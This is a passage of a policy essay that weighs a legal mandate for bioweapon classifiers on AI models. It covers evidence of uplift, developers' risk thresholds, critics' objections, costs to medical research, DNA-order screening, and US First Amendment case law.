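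Developers now claim more than the trial found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for existing weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Many participants in Hong and colleagues' trial fit that description fairly well. The two findings are compatible because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial and is much better than the models tested there. But Anthropic's finding is a judgement based on many tests and made partly as a precaution, and nobody has confirmed it in a laboratory trial of that size.

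Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate the danger of its models, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful and a mandate would bind its competitors. It also has a reason to understate the danger, because such a finding commits it to safeguards that annoy biologists. And it doesn't make the same claim about all its models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives unskilled attackers limited help.

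The companies can sound less worried when they answer journalists. In April, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also thinks current chatbots have a fairly limited effect on the overall risk, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's reporting.

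Even if AI can help, people who want to kill may not use it. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. A project that takes months requires patience that most violent people lack, and the attacker might catch the disease. He replies that terrorists sometimes plan for a long time, as the 9/11 hijackers did, and that the motive has to arise only once. His reply shows that the risk is real but not how large it is. But one in 50,000 is a low threshold, and it seems hard to be confident that the most capable models of 2026 fall below it.

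### Is it too early?

In January 2026 Amodei wanted to start with transparency rules, but by June he had changed his mind. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He still defended his earlier caution, arguing that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

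His main evidence for the change was about hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure, but he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The essay therefore supports binding rules for AI in general better than it supports a classifier mandate. In September, according to enikos.gr, he went further on biology, proposing to ban the use of AI to produce biological weapons and to ban companies from letting their customers use it that way. The second ban could work like the EU's rule on intimate imagery, which lets companies choose their safeguards. It also seems stricter than the draft bill his company showed to Congress the next month.

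Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wants evidence before regulation. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), he praises much of Amodei's January essay but complains that legislators are passing AI rules with little evidence that they work. He would limit intervention to "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and he wants laws to fund data collection and to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless renewed. He does not discuss bioweapon classifiers, but he might accept a mandate for them if he thought the risk proven.

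A legislature that insisted on proof that safeguards are needed would always be judging old models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by the end of that year the models they had tested were well out of date. A trial large enough to settle the matter would probably take longer. An actual attack would also be proof, but nobody wants to wait for one.

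Frazier's sunset clause is a good way to prevent needless rules from staying in force because nobody repeals them, but it is a poor fit for a duty to keep a classifier. Every developer could switch its classifier off on the day the law expired, when models would probably be more dangerous than when it passed. The law could avoid this by requiring a review after three years and continuing the duty unless the legislature voted to end it. It could also apply only to models that reach a threshold like CB-1. An outside evaluator would have to help decide which models met the threshold, since a developer would have a reason not to find that its own model did if the duty would then apply.

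Dean Ball, a policy writer, has a more basic objection. In an early 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that chatbots trained on the internet would add little to what was already there, and that software is the wrong thing to regulate. Software spreads like knowledge, he argued, so enforcing a rule on every model would require something like China's internet censorship. Later evidence has weakened his first point. His second is a strong argument against controlling every copy of a model, but a much weaker one against requiring a classifier on a service that a company runs for paying customers. He accepts standards for the AI that governments buy, which could include a classifier.

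### Would a mandate freeze one technique?

A law that specified one classifier design could make it harder for developers to adopt a better one. A standard that specifies only the result a classifier must achieve mostly avoids this problem.

A less obvious problem with a ban on weakening classifiers is that it can punish companies for starting cautiously. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and narrowed it two months later. It did something similar with hacking for Opus 5.5, choosing a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked on false positives. If the version a company used on the first day became its legal minimum, its lawyers would advise it to start with a narrow classifier. The legal test should therefore be whether a new version catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, regardless of how many requests each blocks in total. Even that might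 discourage a company from starting with a very sensitive threshold, so developers should have a few months after launch to adjust the classifier before the baseline is set.

Official attention can also make a company reluctant to change a safeguard that works badly. In July, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that he suspected Anthropic had improved its classifiers but could not apply the improvements to Fable 5 because of problems with the White House. He offered no proof. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so any such obstacle did not last long in biology.

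### Would it hold back medicine?

Some scientists warn that tighter limits on what AI can do in biology could slow drug discovery, according to SFist. Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford, has used a biological AI model to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions can produce proteins that might help fight cancer, but could also create new toxins. A classifier that blocks work on toxins will sometimes block work on treatments too.

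This cost could easily exceed the cost of computing. If Calder's classifier also delayed research worth $1 billion a year, it would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by about one in 4,500 to be worthwhile, instead of one in 50,000. Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of delayed research, so the scientists' objection is hard to dismiss.

Supporters can reply that biologists already bear much of this burden without any law. Anthropic applies the same expanded biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose research suffers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. But at present, a scientist turned away by one company can try a rival with lighter safeguards. A mandate would prevent both scientists and attackers from doing this, so exemptions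 would matter much more.

A well-drafted law could make exemptions fairer. It could set companies a deadline to decide each application, let applicants appeal, and let a scientist vetted by one developer use that approval with others. It could also give people without an institution a way to apply. The British government has begun to get involved in such access. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent misuse. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models.

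### Would it favour large companies?

Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards protect established companies. Laws often exempt companies below a certain revenue, but he notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the work of complying. If experts, testing and legal advice cost a fixed $20 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $200 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion.

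Exempting small companies would contradict one of the main reasons for a mandate, which is that an attacker will look for the least protected model, whatever its developer's revenue. A threshold based on what a model can do makes more sense, and it would still exempt most start-ups, because few of them train models that capable. For the rest, a government could pay for test questions and outside testers, or for a basic classifier that anyone could use. This would cost little compared with the damage it might prevent.

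Anthropic would benefit from a mandate, so its proposals deserve careful reading, but that doesn't make them wrong. The details of the mandate matter more than Anthropic's motive. A mandate would give the company a head start over its rivals if it required a probe inside the model, as in Anthropic's own design, but not if it required a certain result.

### Would controls on DNA do more?

Ball would rather regulate the physical steps. An attacker who wants to build a virus needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and a government can control these without regulating software. He proposes compulsory screening of DNA orders, export controls on the machines that make DNA, and identity checks at laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. These controls work whether the attacker used any AI model, including a downloaded one, or no AI at all.

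Screening of DNA orders needed improvement. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, according to enikos.gr. The executives may well be sincere, but their companies don't pay for DNA screening. Biosecurity experts gave the new American policy on DNA orders only "tempered praise", according to an article in Science that Homeland Security Newswire lists.

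DNA screening and safeguards on AI each make the other less valuable, so Amodei is only partly right to call screening a complement to those safeguards, not a substitute. Suppose an attacker needs both advice from a model and DNA from a supplier, and that screening and a classifier would each stop 80% of attempts. Without screening, adding the classifier reduces the share of attempts that succeed from 100% to 20%. With screening already in place, it reduces the share from 20% to 4%. The classifier still prevents four-fifths of the remaining attacks, but far fewer in total.

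DNA screening is far from perfect, since the American policy leaves out buyers without federal funding and an attacker can sometimes grow a natural pathogen without ordering any DNA. If it were nearly perfect, a classifier mandate might not be worth the burden on biologists. According to Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access, checks on materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Ball's argument is a better reason to do DNA screening first than to do nothing about AI.

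### Would US courts allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so it does not stop Anthropic from blocking content on its own service. But if a law required Anthropic to run a bioweapon classifier, the company or its users could argue that the government was suppressing speech. No court has ruled on such a law, because no American legislature has passed one.

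The company would first argue that a model's answers are speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and a developer makes similar choices when it trains a model. Users also have a right to receive information. Ball's essay supports this view, calling software "a manifestation of thought". But in May 2025, the federal judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

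The government would reply that it was regulating what the product does. In 2001 a federal appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech but said the order targeted what the code did. The comparison is imperfect because instructions for growing a virus, unlike a program that unlocks a disc by itself, do nothing until a person reads and follows them.

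Instructions for a crime get less protection than general discussion. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. But the publisher in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and the federal crime also requires intent or knowledge. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers usually has neither, so a mandate would go further than the ruling or the statute.

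If a court treated the mandate as a content-based restriction on speech, it would apply strict scrutiny. The government would have to show a compelling interest and prove that a less restrictive rule would not work as well. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that classifiers serve it without blocking too much legitimate biology. The uplift evidence would matter here. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused harm. A developer would cite Hong and colleagues to make a similar argument about uplift.

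The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. The Court deferred to the government's judgement about national security without demanding detailed proof. A mandate for bioweapon classifiers seems closer to *Holder* than to *Brown*, because it concerns practical help with mass violence rather than the influence of fiction. But the people in *Holder* knew which group they were helping, and the Court stressed that they remained free to discuss the same subjects independently.

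Legislators could improve their chances through the drafting.

| Issue | Harder to defend | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier must block | "Dangerous biology" | Detailed, practical help with making or releasing a weapon, excluding published textbook material |
| What the company must do | Run a filter that officials have approved | Achieve a set result by any method |
| Scientists | No exemption | Access after vetting, with a deadline and an appeal |
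| Who can halt a model | An official, with no prompt review | A court, or an official whose order a court quickly reviews |
| Public contracts | A condition covering all the company's products | A condition covering what the government buys |

A government may decide what it wants to buy, but the law limits the conditions it can attach to its money. In 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt an official position against prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV. A company could argue that a contract condition requiring safeguards on its public chatbot likewise uses government money to control speech outside the contract.

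A law requiring disclosure instead of a classifier would carry less legal risk, but a court could still block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report whether a classifier detects weapons requests would probably fare better in court, because that information is more factual and less political.

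Some ways of writing the law that would help it survive a court challenge would also weaken its protection. A law that listed the pathogens it covered would be clearer than one that referred to biological weapons in general, and judges dislike vague limits on speech. But an attacker could ask about a pathogen that was not on the list, and a model that could design a new pathogen would be dangerous because no list could include that pathogen.
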